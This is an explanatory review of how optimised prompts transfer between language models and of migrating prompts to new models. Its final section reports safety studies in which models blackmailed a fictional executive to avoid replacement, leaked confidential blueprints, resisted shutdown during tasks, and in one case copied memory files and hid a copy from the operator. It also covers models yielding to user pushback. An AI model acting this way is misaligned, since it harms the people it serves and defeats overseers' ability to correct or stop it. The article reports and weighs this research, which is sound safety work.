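To test transfer, Lesort and colleagues took one optimised prompt from each of seven source models and ran it unchanged on the seven other models. Luna was only a target, because its best prompt was the starting prompt. The transferred prompt beat the target's own baseline in 31 of the 49 pairs, did worse in 16 and matched it in 2.

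How well a prompt transferred depended heavily on the model it was found on. Jev is one of the weakest models in the study, yet its prompt improved the scores of all seven others, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, a larger gain than any optimiser achieved by searching on DeepSeek directly. Without Jev's prompt, the transfers produced 24 improvements and 16 losses. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's prompt had the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. A prompt's gain on its source model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on other models.

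Several features of the experiment limit its conclusions. Lesort and colleagues chose each source prompt by its score on the 559 test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. This favors prompts that suit those particular puzzles, and would tend to inflate the gains on both the source model and other models. The significance tests for individual pairs are again unadjusted. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in every run, so any difference on that model counted as significant.

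Each source model also contributed only one prompt, and the prompts came from different optimisers. The GPT-4o Mini prompt, for instance, came from COPRO. A second search on Jev might produce a prompt that works poorly on other models, so one good prompt doesn't establish that Jev is a good model to search on.

### Transfer on other tasks

Prompts transferred less successfully in a larger set of swaps. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA separately on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task was ANLI R3, in which a model decides whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested each model's prompt on every other model, using 400 test items. Across the 110 swaps, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points from the receiving model's own baseline. The receiving models kept the same answer on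 90.4% of items, so most of the transferred prompts had little effect. Each search had only 20 steps, which may have been too few to find very useful prompts.

Two papers that introduced optimisers report better results. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had found on Qwen3 8B and ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) took prompts that GRACE had found on DeepSeek-V3 and ran them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GRACE learns from successes as well as failures, and rewrites the prompt in shorter, more general terms when progress stalls. Both teams also ran the search directly on the GPT model, which shows how much of the possible gain comes from using a prompt found on another model.

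| Task | Starting prompt | Borrowed prompt | Prompt found on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GEPA: Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini** | | | |
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| Delegating requests without leaking private details (PUPA) | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
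| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| **GRACE: DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1** | | | |
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 |
| Classifying translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Recommending films | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| Inferences about people's beliefs | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |

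GEPA prompts found on another model added 9.0 points on average when used on GPT-4.1 Mini, about three quarters of the 12.2 added by prompts found on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. They also beat prompts from three other optimisers that had searched on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. But half of their gain came from HotpotQA. On the two sets of mathematics problems, they added a third or less of what the prompts found on GPT-4.1 Mini did, and their 3.3-point gain on AIME-2025 is equivalent to one problem in 30.

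GRACE's prompts added 5.9 points on GPT-4.1, less than a third of the 19.5 points gained by searching on that model, and they lowered the score on one of the five tasks. On Llama 3.3 70B, they raised the average from 77.9% to 85.2% without lowering the score on any task. Shi and colleagues evaluated several leading prompts on the test questions and reported the best result, so all their figures are probably somewhat too high.

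A prompt found on another model can therefore perform much better than the starting prompt and still much worse than one found on the target model itself. Whether transfer looks successful depends on which of these two prompts is the baseline.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the prompts contain. Some optimised prompts describe the task, as GEPA's HotpotQA prompt does, and any model that lacks this description can use it. Others correct mistakes that one model happens to make. Chlenski and colleagues explain their results by saying that a prompt adapted to one model's failures generally doesn't fix another's. They also gave all 11 models the same set of optimised prompts and measured, item by item, how each prompt shifted a model's confidence in its answers. The shifts in one model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in another's.

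GRACE's results on naming shapes fit this explanation well. DeepSeek-V3 reached 97.0% and GPT-4.1 reached 94.5%, each with a prompt found on that model, so both can do the task. But DeepSeek-V3's prompt raised GPT-4.1's score only from 43% to 52%, so GPT-4.1 evidently needed different guidance. The film prompt, by contrast, raised GPT-4.1's score by 17 points and Llama's by 24.

A search can even find wording that affects accuracy but has nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's scoring so that it looked for prompts that lowered accuracy while still stating the task correctly. It found one that scattered trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins among the instructions. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. If irrelevant sentences can lower accuracy this much, an ordinary search may also pick up phrases that help one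 model for reasons unrelated to the problem.

Formatting errors are a plausible example of a fault that varies between models. The chess benchmark counts an answer in the wrong format as incorrect, and with the starting prompt the share of illegal or unreadable moves ranged from 0.5% for Luna to 9.0% for Muse Spark. An instruction that fixes the format helps Muse Spark more than Luna. Jev can choose only from the legal moves, so a search on Jev can improve results only through better chess advice, not by correcting the format. That may be why the prompt found on Jev worked so well on other models, though nobody has tested this.

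Worked examples may transfer to other models less well than written advice. SIMBA's prompts for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite consisted mostly of examples, and BootstrapFewShot, which adds only examples, raised that model's score by 6.1 points but lowered the average scores of four others. The examples showed a position and the correct move with no reasoning in between, so they gave no explanation to models that don't benefit from the pattern alone.

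An optimised prompt can add more when the starting prompt is vague. HotpotQA's one-line instruction left out most of what the second search was for, and the borrowed prompt supplied it. But a weak start doesn't guarantee a large gain. The chess instruction was just as brief, and most gains on that task were small even on the source model. GPT-4.1 started lower on naming shapes than on any other GRACE task, but the borrowed prompt gave it less than a fifth of the possible gain.

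The kind of task probably sets a limit as well. A prompt can tell a model how to plan a search or which details to keep private, but it can't add much skill at calculation or at seeing several chess moves ahead. On ANLI, a model doesn't need to be told what the three labels mean, and a prompt may mainly shift the boundaries between them. If models start with different biases toward particular labels, a shift that corrects one model would overcorrect another. This would explain the slightly negative average, but Chlenski and colleagues tested transfer on only one task, so they can't separate the effect of the task from that of the models.

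### Short prompts and general prompts

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened a 1,749-character example in a prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas. For each of six open models, a program deleted pieces of the example and kept each deletion that left the model's formulas unchanged. On average, it removed 65% of the characters.

They then ran each shortened prompt on the other five models. At a temperature of zero, 22 of the 30 model pairs produced usable output, which matched the full prompt's output 78% of the time on average. Counting the eight failures as zero lowers the average to 57%. At a temperature of 0.5, 28 pairs produced usable output.

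The most heavily cut prompts worked worst on other models. The program cut Llama 3.3 70B's example to about 29 tokens, and other models reproduced the original output less than half the time on average. It cut Qwen2.5 32B's to about 63 tokens at temperature 0, and that version worked on no other model. At temperature 0.5, it left about 97 tokens of the Qwen prompt, which worked on all five other models with an average match of 93%. The program removed any text the source model could do without, including text that other models still needed.

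The experiment used a single example prompt and measured whether the output stayed the same, so it doesn't show how a gain in accuracy would transfer. Longer prompts didn't always transfer better, since Gemma 2 9B's example, at about 90 tokens, produced a closer match on other models than Mistral Small's, at about 153.

GRACE also shortens prompts, but by merging repeated points and replacing details of particular cases with general rules. Shi and colleagues compared its prompts with those of PromptAgent, the search procedure that Davari and colleagues had set out to improve. On GPT-4.1, GRACE's prompts kept 35% of the gain they had produced on DeepSeek-V3, while PromptAgent's kept 20%. On Llama, the figures were 43% and 18%. The two optimisers differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of shortening, but the results are consistent with the idea that removing details specific to a few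 cases helps a prompt work on other models, while removing everything that one model can guess has the opposite effect.

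## Moving a working prompt to a new model

A team with a tuned prompt will eventually have to run it on another model, because the provider retires the old one or a competitor offers something better or cheaper. The team can reuse the prompt unchanged, repeat the prompt search on the new model, have a language model rewrite the prompt for the new model, or start again from a short description of the task. Experiments that swap optimised prompts between models suggest that reusing a prompt unchanged often loses some of the improvement that optimising for the new model could achieve.

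### What direct reuse loses

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call this loss "model drifting", although neither model changes. Let A(M, T, p) be the score of model M on task T with prompt p, and let p*_s and p*_t be the best prompts found for the source model and the target model. The transfer gap is

Δ(s → t) = A(M_t, T, p*_s) − A(M_t, T, p*_t)

A gap of −10 means that the target scores ten percentage points less with the borrowed prompt than with its own best one.

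On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.47% with its own optimised prompt and 68.70% with the one optimised for GPT-5, a gap of 10.8 points. GPT-5 scored 99.39% with its own prompt and 96.95% with Llama's. This gap is only 2.4 points, or four tasks, because GPT-5 solves nearly all of them with either prompt.

The paper's opening example is a move from GPT-4o to o3, where the reused prompt scores 92.27% and the best prompt found for o3 scores 98.37%. However, the reused prompt was a general one written by people, and nobody had optimised it for GPT-4o. The 6.1-point difference is therefore the gain from searching for a better prompt on o3, and it would exist even if the team had never used GPT-4o.

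### How PromptBridge translates a prompt

PromptBridge learns from other tasks how prompts for two models tend to differ, and applies the difference to the prompt that has to move:

1. The user chooses calibration tasks, which need not include the task the prompt is for. Wang and colleagues used 54 sets of programming questions.
2. For each set, a search finds one prompt that works well on the old model and one that works well on the new model. It tries a prompt on 20 questions and has GPT-5 rewrite it after failures. In the score that decides between prompts, 80% depends on how closely the answers match the reference answers and 20% on whether the code is well formed and safe.
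3. GPT-5 reads the pairs of prompts and summarises how those for the new model differ from those for the old one.
4. GPT-5 receives this summary together with the prompt to be moved, and rewrites the prompt for the new model.

The fourth step takes a single call, but under the published settings the second can take up to 4,400 calls to the model in each search, or about 475,000 over all 108 searches. A search makes fewer calls on questions the model already solves. A team with one prompt and some labelled examples would do better to search on its own task. PromptBridge makes more sense for a company with hundreds of prompts, or for tasks that have no labelled examples.

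The prompt that PromptBridge produced for o3 requires the exact function names in the problem, Python code with no commentary, and attention to cases such as empty inputs and duplicates. Except for an opening line that identifies the model as o3, nearly all of it would suit any model. Some of the gain may therefore come from generally better instructions rather than adaptation to o3.

### What the translation recovers

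Wang and colleagues moved GPT-4o's prompt to six other models and tested it on five sets of programming problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent, except for the last column, which is in percentage points. The "GPT-5 rewrite" column shows results for prompts that GPT-5 rewrote when given only the names of the test and the new model.

| New model | Reused prompt | GPT-5 rewrite | PromptBridge | PromptBridge's gain over reuse |
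|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 | +5.5 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 | +5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 | +5.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.6 | 38.9 | 40.6 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5 | 30.2 | 29.8 | +6.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 | +0.9 |

PromptBridge did better than reusing the original prompt in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and test, with an average gain of 4.5 points. But the plain rewrite, which needs no calibration, achieved about half of that gain (2.3 points).

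For o3, prompts found by searching on each test directly averaged 69.8%. Reused prompts fell 6.3 points short of that, and translation recovered 5.5 of those points. For o4-mini, the translated prompts averaged 70.7%, which was higher than the 68.0% for directly optimised ones. The "best" prompt in the definition of the transfer gap is therefore only the best that one search found, and the true gap could be larger.

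The large percentages in the paper's abstract are relative gains. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, o3 resolved 33.4% with a prompt optimised for o4-mini and 46.0% after translation, a gain of 12.6 percentage points. The paper reports a relative gain of 27.39%, which is 12.6 divided by 46.0, but its own formula divides by the score before translation, which gives 37.7%. The 39.44% gain reported for o3 on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, is also relative. On SWE-bench Verified, reusing the o4-mini prompt without translation did no harm, since o3 resolved only 32.0% with the default prompt.

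The method has weaknesses. In a system of four cooperating agents, Wang and colleagues changed the model behind just one agent at a time, and the old prompt beat the translated one in four of six swaps. Translation also needs a strong model to do the rewriting. When Qwen3 32B replaced GPT-5 in steps 3 and 4, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 36.9% on two tests with the resulting prompts, compared with 45.0% with the reused prompt and 52.2% with GPT-5's translation. Showing the rewriting model a few pairs of prompts instead of a summary gave erratic results, possibly because the model copied details of the example tasks.

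Nearly all the evidence comes from programming. On a travel-planning test with 180 requests, translating the prompts raised the number of fully acceptable plans by o3 from 6 to 13. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Six of the seven authors work at Accenture, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI and could sell such a method to its clients.

### Which parts of a prompt carry over

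Amazon has studied the same problem on a task from its own business, in which a model reads a product listing and returns attributes such as color or screen size. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) used 128,000 labelled examples of this task in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*. They divide a prompt into three parts. The semantic part defines the attributes and the rules for choosing values. The structural part sets the output format and what to write when a value is missing. The interface part follows a particular provider's conventions, such as how a prompt separates system instructions from user messages.

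Their program keeps the semantic part word for word and tries different versions of the other two. It rejects any version that breaks the required format or Amazon's policies. It scores the rest as

U = J − λ · Risk

where J is accuracy on sample listings, Risk rises when outputs break the rules or vary from one attempt to the next, and λ sets how much that matters. Most searches settled within 8 to 13 trials.

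Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that instructions about meaning carry over reliably, while output formats and provider-specific conventions need adapting. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test whether the instructions carry over. The program never changed them, so nobody knows whether new ones would have done better.

The figures also show that a whole prompt can carry over quite well. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted values that are right with the share of correct values that the model finds. All are for text without images.

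| Model | Reused word for word | Translated | Change in cost per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.05 | 76.50 | +19% |
| Nova Pro | 74.84 | 76.28 | +19% |
| Nova Premier | 77.47 | 77.94 | +4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70 | 78.26 | +217% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.92 | 77.49 | +217% |

Translation added between 0.5 and 1.5 points. On the two Claude models, it added about half a point and more than tripled the cost. The study also reports larger gains, but those came from prompts that gave the model product photos, which the reused prompts did not.

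The clearer benefit is less labor. Experts took about 60 working days to write a prompt for each model, while the program needed two days of supervision to reach nearly the same score. All the authors work at Amazon, which sells the Nova models and benefits if customers can easily switch to them.

Suppose an online shop has a short prompt of this kind, written for an older model. The table shows what would probably carry over to a new model, based on Amazon's three parts and the interface changes described earlier.

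| Part of the request | What it does | Likely to survive? |
|---|---|---|
| "Give the item's color and size." | States the task | Yes |
| "Use the color the seller names, even if the photo looks different." | Settles unclear cases | Yes |
| "Write NA if the product has no size." | Sets a fallback value | Probably, but check the outputs |
| "Return JSON with the fields color and size." | Sets the format | Check, or use the provider's structured outputs |
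| "Be concise." | Corrects a habit of the old model | Doubtful |
| "Answer directly without deliberating." | Limits reasoning | Doubtful |
| Temperature of 0 | Reduces variation | No, on many current models |
| An opening brace as prefill | Forces JSON | No, on many current models |

### What the providers' guides say

The current migration guides support the lower half of that table. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models, so developers should reconsider lines such as "be concise". Requests to the model must also leave out temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives almost the same reasoning example as the table. A line asking the model to answer without deliberating usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or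 above. If the shop had also set a tight limit on output tokens, Fable 5.2 could use them all on reasoning and return no answer. Anthropic advises customers to delete such lines and lower the effort setting. For Gemini 4, Google tells developers to remove both temperature and prefilled replies.

An unchanged prompt can reach a new model in a different form or run under different default settings. From GPT-6.2 onwards, one of OpenAI's interfaces places top-level instructions after the user's input. A request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Fable 5.2. A team that changes only the model's name could easily attribute the resulting difference to the wording of its prompt.

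Providers disagree about how much to rewrite prompts for a new version, and their advice varies from release to release. Anthropic expected prompts for Claude Fable 5 to work well on its successor without changes, according to *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, and describes the next step to 5.2 as "mostly drop-in". The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI gave the opposite advice for GPT-5.5, telling developers to start again with the smallest prompt that does the job. Google says most applications need few changes, but that it is hard to predict which ones without testing. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* refers readers to a separate prompting page for each current model, so the company evidently doesn't expect the same advice to suit every model in its own family.

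The changes the guides recommend are mostly cuts to the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that detailed instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower quality. An old request to show the model's reasoning can trigger a refusal. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* is one of the few guides to offer figures. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by "roughly 10–15%" and used 41% to 66% fewer tokens. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and doesn't specify whether the score gain is relative or absolute.

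Model developers know their models better than anyone, and their guides are the best source on which requests will fail. The guides are weaker evidence on quality, because the developers publish few of the underlying tests and have a commercial interest in customers moving to new models.

### Testing templates on a smaller model

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *S2LPP* that small and large models tend to do best with the same prompt templates (the fixed wording around a question), both when answering questions and when judging whether one statement follows from another. So they saved money by letting a small model pick the template for a larger one. Across fourteen models, the templates picked this way consistently performed as well as the best candidate.

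This seems at odds with *PromptBridge*, which reports relative losses of up to 50–70% on one programming test when optimised prompts moved between sizes of Llama or Qwen. But Cheng and colleagues ranked ready-made templates, and a ranking can hold even if every score changes. *PromptBridge* tested optimised prompts, which may contain corrections for one model's particular mistakes. It is also unclear whether the 50–70% loss is measured against the smaller model's score with its own best prompt or against the larger model's score, which would be higher anyway. A team could reasonably use a cheap model to narrow down a list of templates, then test the last few on the model it intends to use.

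### Whether to keep the old technique

A translated prompt keeps a technique that the new model may no longer need, as has happened with step-by-step instructions. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for this by comparing 35 techniques from papers at ICSE 2026, a leading software engineering conference, each against a single prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026.

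A language model wrote the prompts from the text of each paper and a few sample inputs and outputs. Salsabil and colleagues did not refine the prompts for performance. Claude received one call per problem, with no tools and no chance to correct its answer. The team scored the answers by the original paper's measures and compared them with the published results. A budget of $15 per paper covered the full test data for 15 techniques and a sample for the other 20.

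The single prompt was counted as doing better throughout than 13 techniques (37%). Against another 9, it won on some measures or datasets and lost on others. The 63% figure (22 techniques) counts these mixed results as successful replacements. The 37% figure is also slightly generous, because one of the 13 is a program-repair system that the prompt beat in ten programming languages but not in Java, where the prompt scored 66% and the system 86%.

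The results depended heavily on the task. The prompt beat six of nine techniques outright for generating code, but only one of eleven for finding bugs. It beat all three techniques that generate several solutions and choose among them, and five of the nine that divide the reasoning into stages. A newer model can apparently do much of what these techniques do without being prompted to.

Techniques were more likely to keep outperforming a single prompt if they gave the model information it couldn't get from the input. One such technique detects a flaw in blockchain programs that lets someone reuse a signature. It first runs a program analysis to trace which code affects the signature check, and it reaches an F1 score of 88.5, compared with 40.0 for the best single prompt. Four of the five techniques built on domain-specific rules or procedures also beat the single prompt.

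Salsabil and colleagues also tried adding a description of the paper's method to the prompt. The new prompt was 80% longer on average, but it did better on only 12 techniques, did worse on 14, and had mixed results on 9. When a method relies on program analysis, describing the analysis doesn't give the model the results of running it.

The published results for the techniques came from older models, ranging from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4.1, and nobody reran the techniques on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the notation of the first section, the study compares S_new(p₀), the simple prompt on the new model, with S_old(p₁), the technique on an older one. It doesn't measure Δ_new, the technique's gain on the new model, which a team needs to know when deciding what to keep.

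Suppose a technique scored 60% on the old model and the simple prompt scores 75% on the new one. On the new model, the technique might score 85% and still be worth using, or score 70% and make results worse. The study shows that a better model can make up for the loss of a technique, not that the technique has stopped helping.

Claude's training data may also have included some of the test problems. The single prompt, in at least one version, matched or beat every technique tested on HumanEval, whose problems have been public since 2021. The older models' training data probably included them too, so the effect on the comparison is uncertain. The authors are all at the University of Virginia and, unlike those at Accenture and Amazon, have no evident product to sell.

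OpenAI suggests that a team with a working prompt and a set of test cases remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerun the same tests. This measures Δ_new for each group directly, so the team can keep only those that still help.

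## Instructions meant to stop harmful behaviour

An instruction not to do harm has to meet a stricter standard than a prompt meant to raise accuracy, because each failure may hurt somebody. Researchers have tested such instructions on agents, language models that act through software, for instance by sending emails or running commands. The instructions usually made harmful acts less common, but the size of the effect varied widely between models.

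### A simulated office

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, reports tests of 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex that day, which gave the model a chance to blackmail the executive. In another, a competitor asked for a military contractor's confidential blueprints.

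Anthropic varied two sources of pressure. The system prompt could give the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction, and the emails could include a threat to replace the model. The table gives the percentage of runs with a harmful act for nine of the models. Each percentage is based on 100 runs.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
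|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When neither source of pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, in a single run. A low rate in one scenario did not predict a low rate in the other. Qwen3 seldom blackmailed the executive but leaked the blueprints in three quarters of runs.

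The first two columns also suggest that the same change of text can affect models very differently. Without the conflicting goal, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, while Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%. The emails were also changed to say that the replacement had the same goals as the current model, so the system prompt line may not account for the whole difference.

### Forbidding the act

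Anthropic added three prohibitions to the system prompt, including "Do not spread non-business personal affairs or use them as leverage." Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%. The main report gives these figures only for Opus 4, so we can't tell from them whether the prohibitions would work better or worse on GPT or Gemini.

The goal a model was given could affect its behaviour as much as a prohibition did. In espionage runs without a threat of replacement, Opus 4 leaked the documents 84% of the time when its goal was individual autonomy, 57% when it was American interests, and 2% when it was to put ethical principles first.

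Anthropic concludes from the models' written reasoning that the harmful acts were deliberate. Several models noted that blackmail was unethical and then chose it as the best way to reach their goal. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer, and the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic had closed off the honest alternatives, placed the compromising facts close together, and revised the prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often. Opus 4 also blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that such experiments show that this behavior is possible but not that it is common.

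### Telling a model to allow shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 13 models on a simpler conflict in more than 100,000 trials. Each model solved mathematics problems on a test computer and ran a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a message warning that the next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown so that it could continue.

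Ukranews reported that eight models resisted shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts when given no instruction about it. Six still did so when told to allow shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 usually let the shutdown happen either way.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade made clear that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt added that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

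According to Perez, most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This may explain a conflicting figure in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, which reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The 97% probably comes from runs with the instruction in the system prompt.

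A participant in a one-week research project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated part of the experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. With the instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. The difference could be due to chance, so the small replication broadly supports Palisade's result for o4-mini.

### Unclear instructions or a habit of finishing tasks

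Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions. The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without making clear which request took priority.

To test this, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of several prompts. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting any response other than immediately running the command as a failure to comply. Gemini complied in 7% of runs without advance notice and in 84% when told beforehand to allow shutdown. Compliance reached 100% when the prompt stated that shutdown took precedence over everything else. That prompt also told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. The researchers made both changes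 at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

The clearer wording carried over to another family. Neither o3 nor o4-mini tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with it, and the BlueDot participant found no resistance in 100 runs of o4-mini with similar wording. All three models also complied fully when told that a newer model would replace them. These results are good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in this setting, but weaker evidence that the wording works on every model, because Google DeepMind did not test it on Grok 4, which had responded least to Palisade's milder instructions.

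Palisade's researchers agree that unclear instructions play a part but don't think they explain everything. In an update quoted by Live Science, they say some models most likely learn during training to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions carefully. The two explanations are compatible, since a model trained this way would tend to resolve an unclear instruction in favor of finishing the task.

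Thorstad adds that the study used only one task, in which no serious harm was at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from a single model. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, a reader raised the opposite concern, that an instruction to accept shutdown may stop a model from resisting shutdown but leave it free to take other unwanted steps towards its goal, and that a user can't list all of those steps in advance.

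### Newer models in 2026

Newer Claude models do much better on the original blackmail test, but the improvement came with the new models rather than with a better prohibition in the prompt. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites substantial progress reported by Anthropic. It gives a blackmail rate of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

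Lynch and colleagues still found new scenarios in which recent models disobeyed. In one simulation, they instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. Gemini instead copied its memory files and hid one of the copies from the operator. The researchers were looking for striking failures, so this example doesn't indicate how often they occur.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report rates for a different kind of shutdown test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. Six versions of the request gave different reasons for stopping, such as an emergency elsewhere or a nearly exhausted token budget. The main experiment covered seven models and 63,000 trials. Its instructions identified a trusted operator and let the model check whether the request carried that operator's digital signature.

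An earlier set of runs had no such check. The table compares the two sets of runs on SWE-bench Verified, which contains software issues, and Terminal-Bench 2, which contains command-line tasks. Each figure is the percentage of requests that the model did not obey.

| Model | SWE-bench: no check | SWE-bench: with check | Terminal-Bench: no check | Terminal-Bench: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
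| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.7 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 29.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

Compliance was much better with the check for most models, though the size of the improvement varied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no improvement on Terminal-Bench. The figures for runs without the check are less precise because those runs used only 300 responses per model and benchmark, compared with 3,000 in the main experiment.

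Doubt about who sent the request can't explain all the remaining failures. In a third set of tests, based on real developers' recorded conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In some replies, the model took the request as a reason to hurry. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its token budget was nearly used up, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" first.

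A model can also stop too readily. Biyani and colleagues placed 32 unauthorised shutdown requests in data that each agent was reading, where the right response was to continue. Without the signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times, Claude Fable 5 once and Qwen3.8 27B never. Qwen also ignored nearly half of the genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, so its result is weak evidence that it can tell genuine requests from unauthorised ones.

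### Holding a position when the user pushes back

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a more ordinary problem. For example, a model may give up a correct answer because the user objects. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt meant to prevent similar behaviour in a workplace setting.

One study tested three open models on 96 multiple-choice decisions from 12 regulated fields, such as whether to skip a required step. After each choice, the model received a follow-up message challenging its decision. The prompt being tested described the model as an assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable, and included the line "Pressure is a signal, not a command" and three invented memories of refusing to cut corners. Each model faced every item five times, with and without this prompt.

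| Model | Correct after pushback, without the text | With the text | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

The text cut Gemma's errors by about two thirds and had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. Gemma had the worst baseline and so the most room to improve, but GLM still made errors in 6% of runs, so a lack of room for improvement can't fully explain its result. The intervals for Gemma and DeepSeek overlap, so the difference between them is less certain.

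Asking the models about their intentions would not have revealed that some runs would end in a violation. Before each decision, Kang and colleagues asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A separate model rated the stated commitment to the policy at four or five out of five in every run, including those that ended in a violation.

These decisions had fixed right answers under written rules, so the results provide little evidence about flattery or excessive praise for a user's work. A different instruction would have to address those.

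### Why the same sentence has different force

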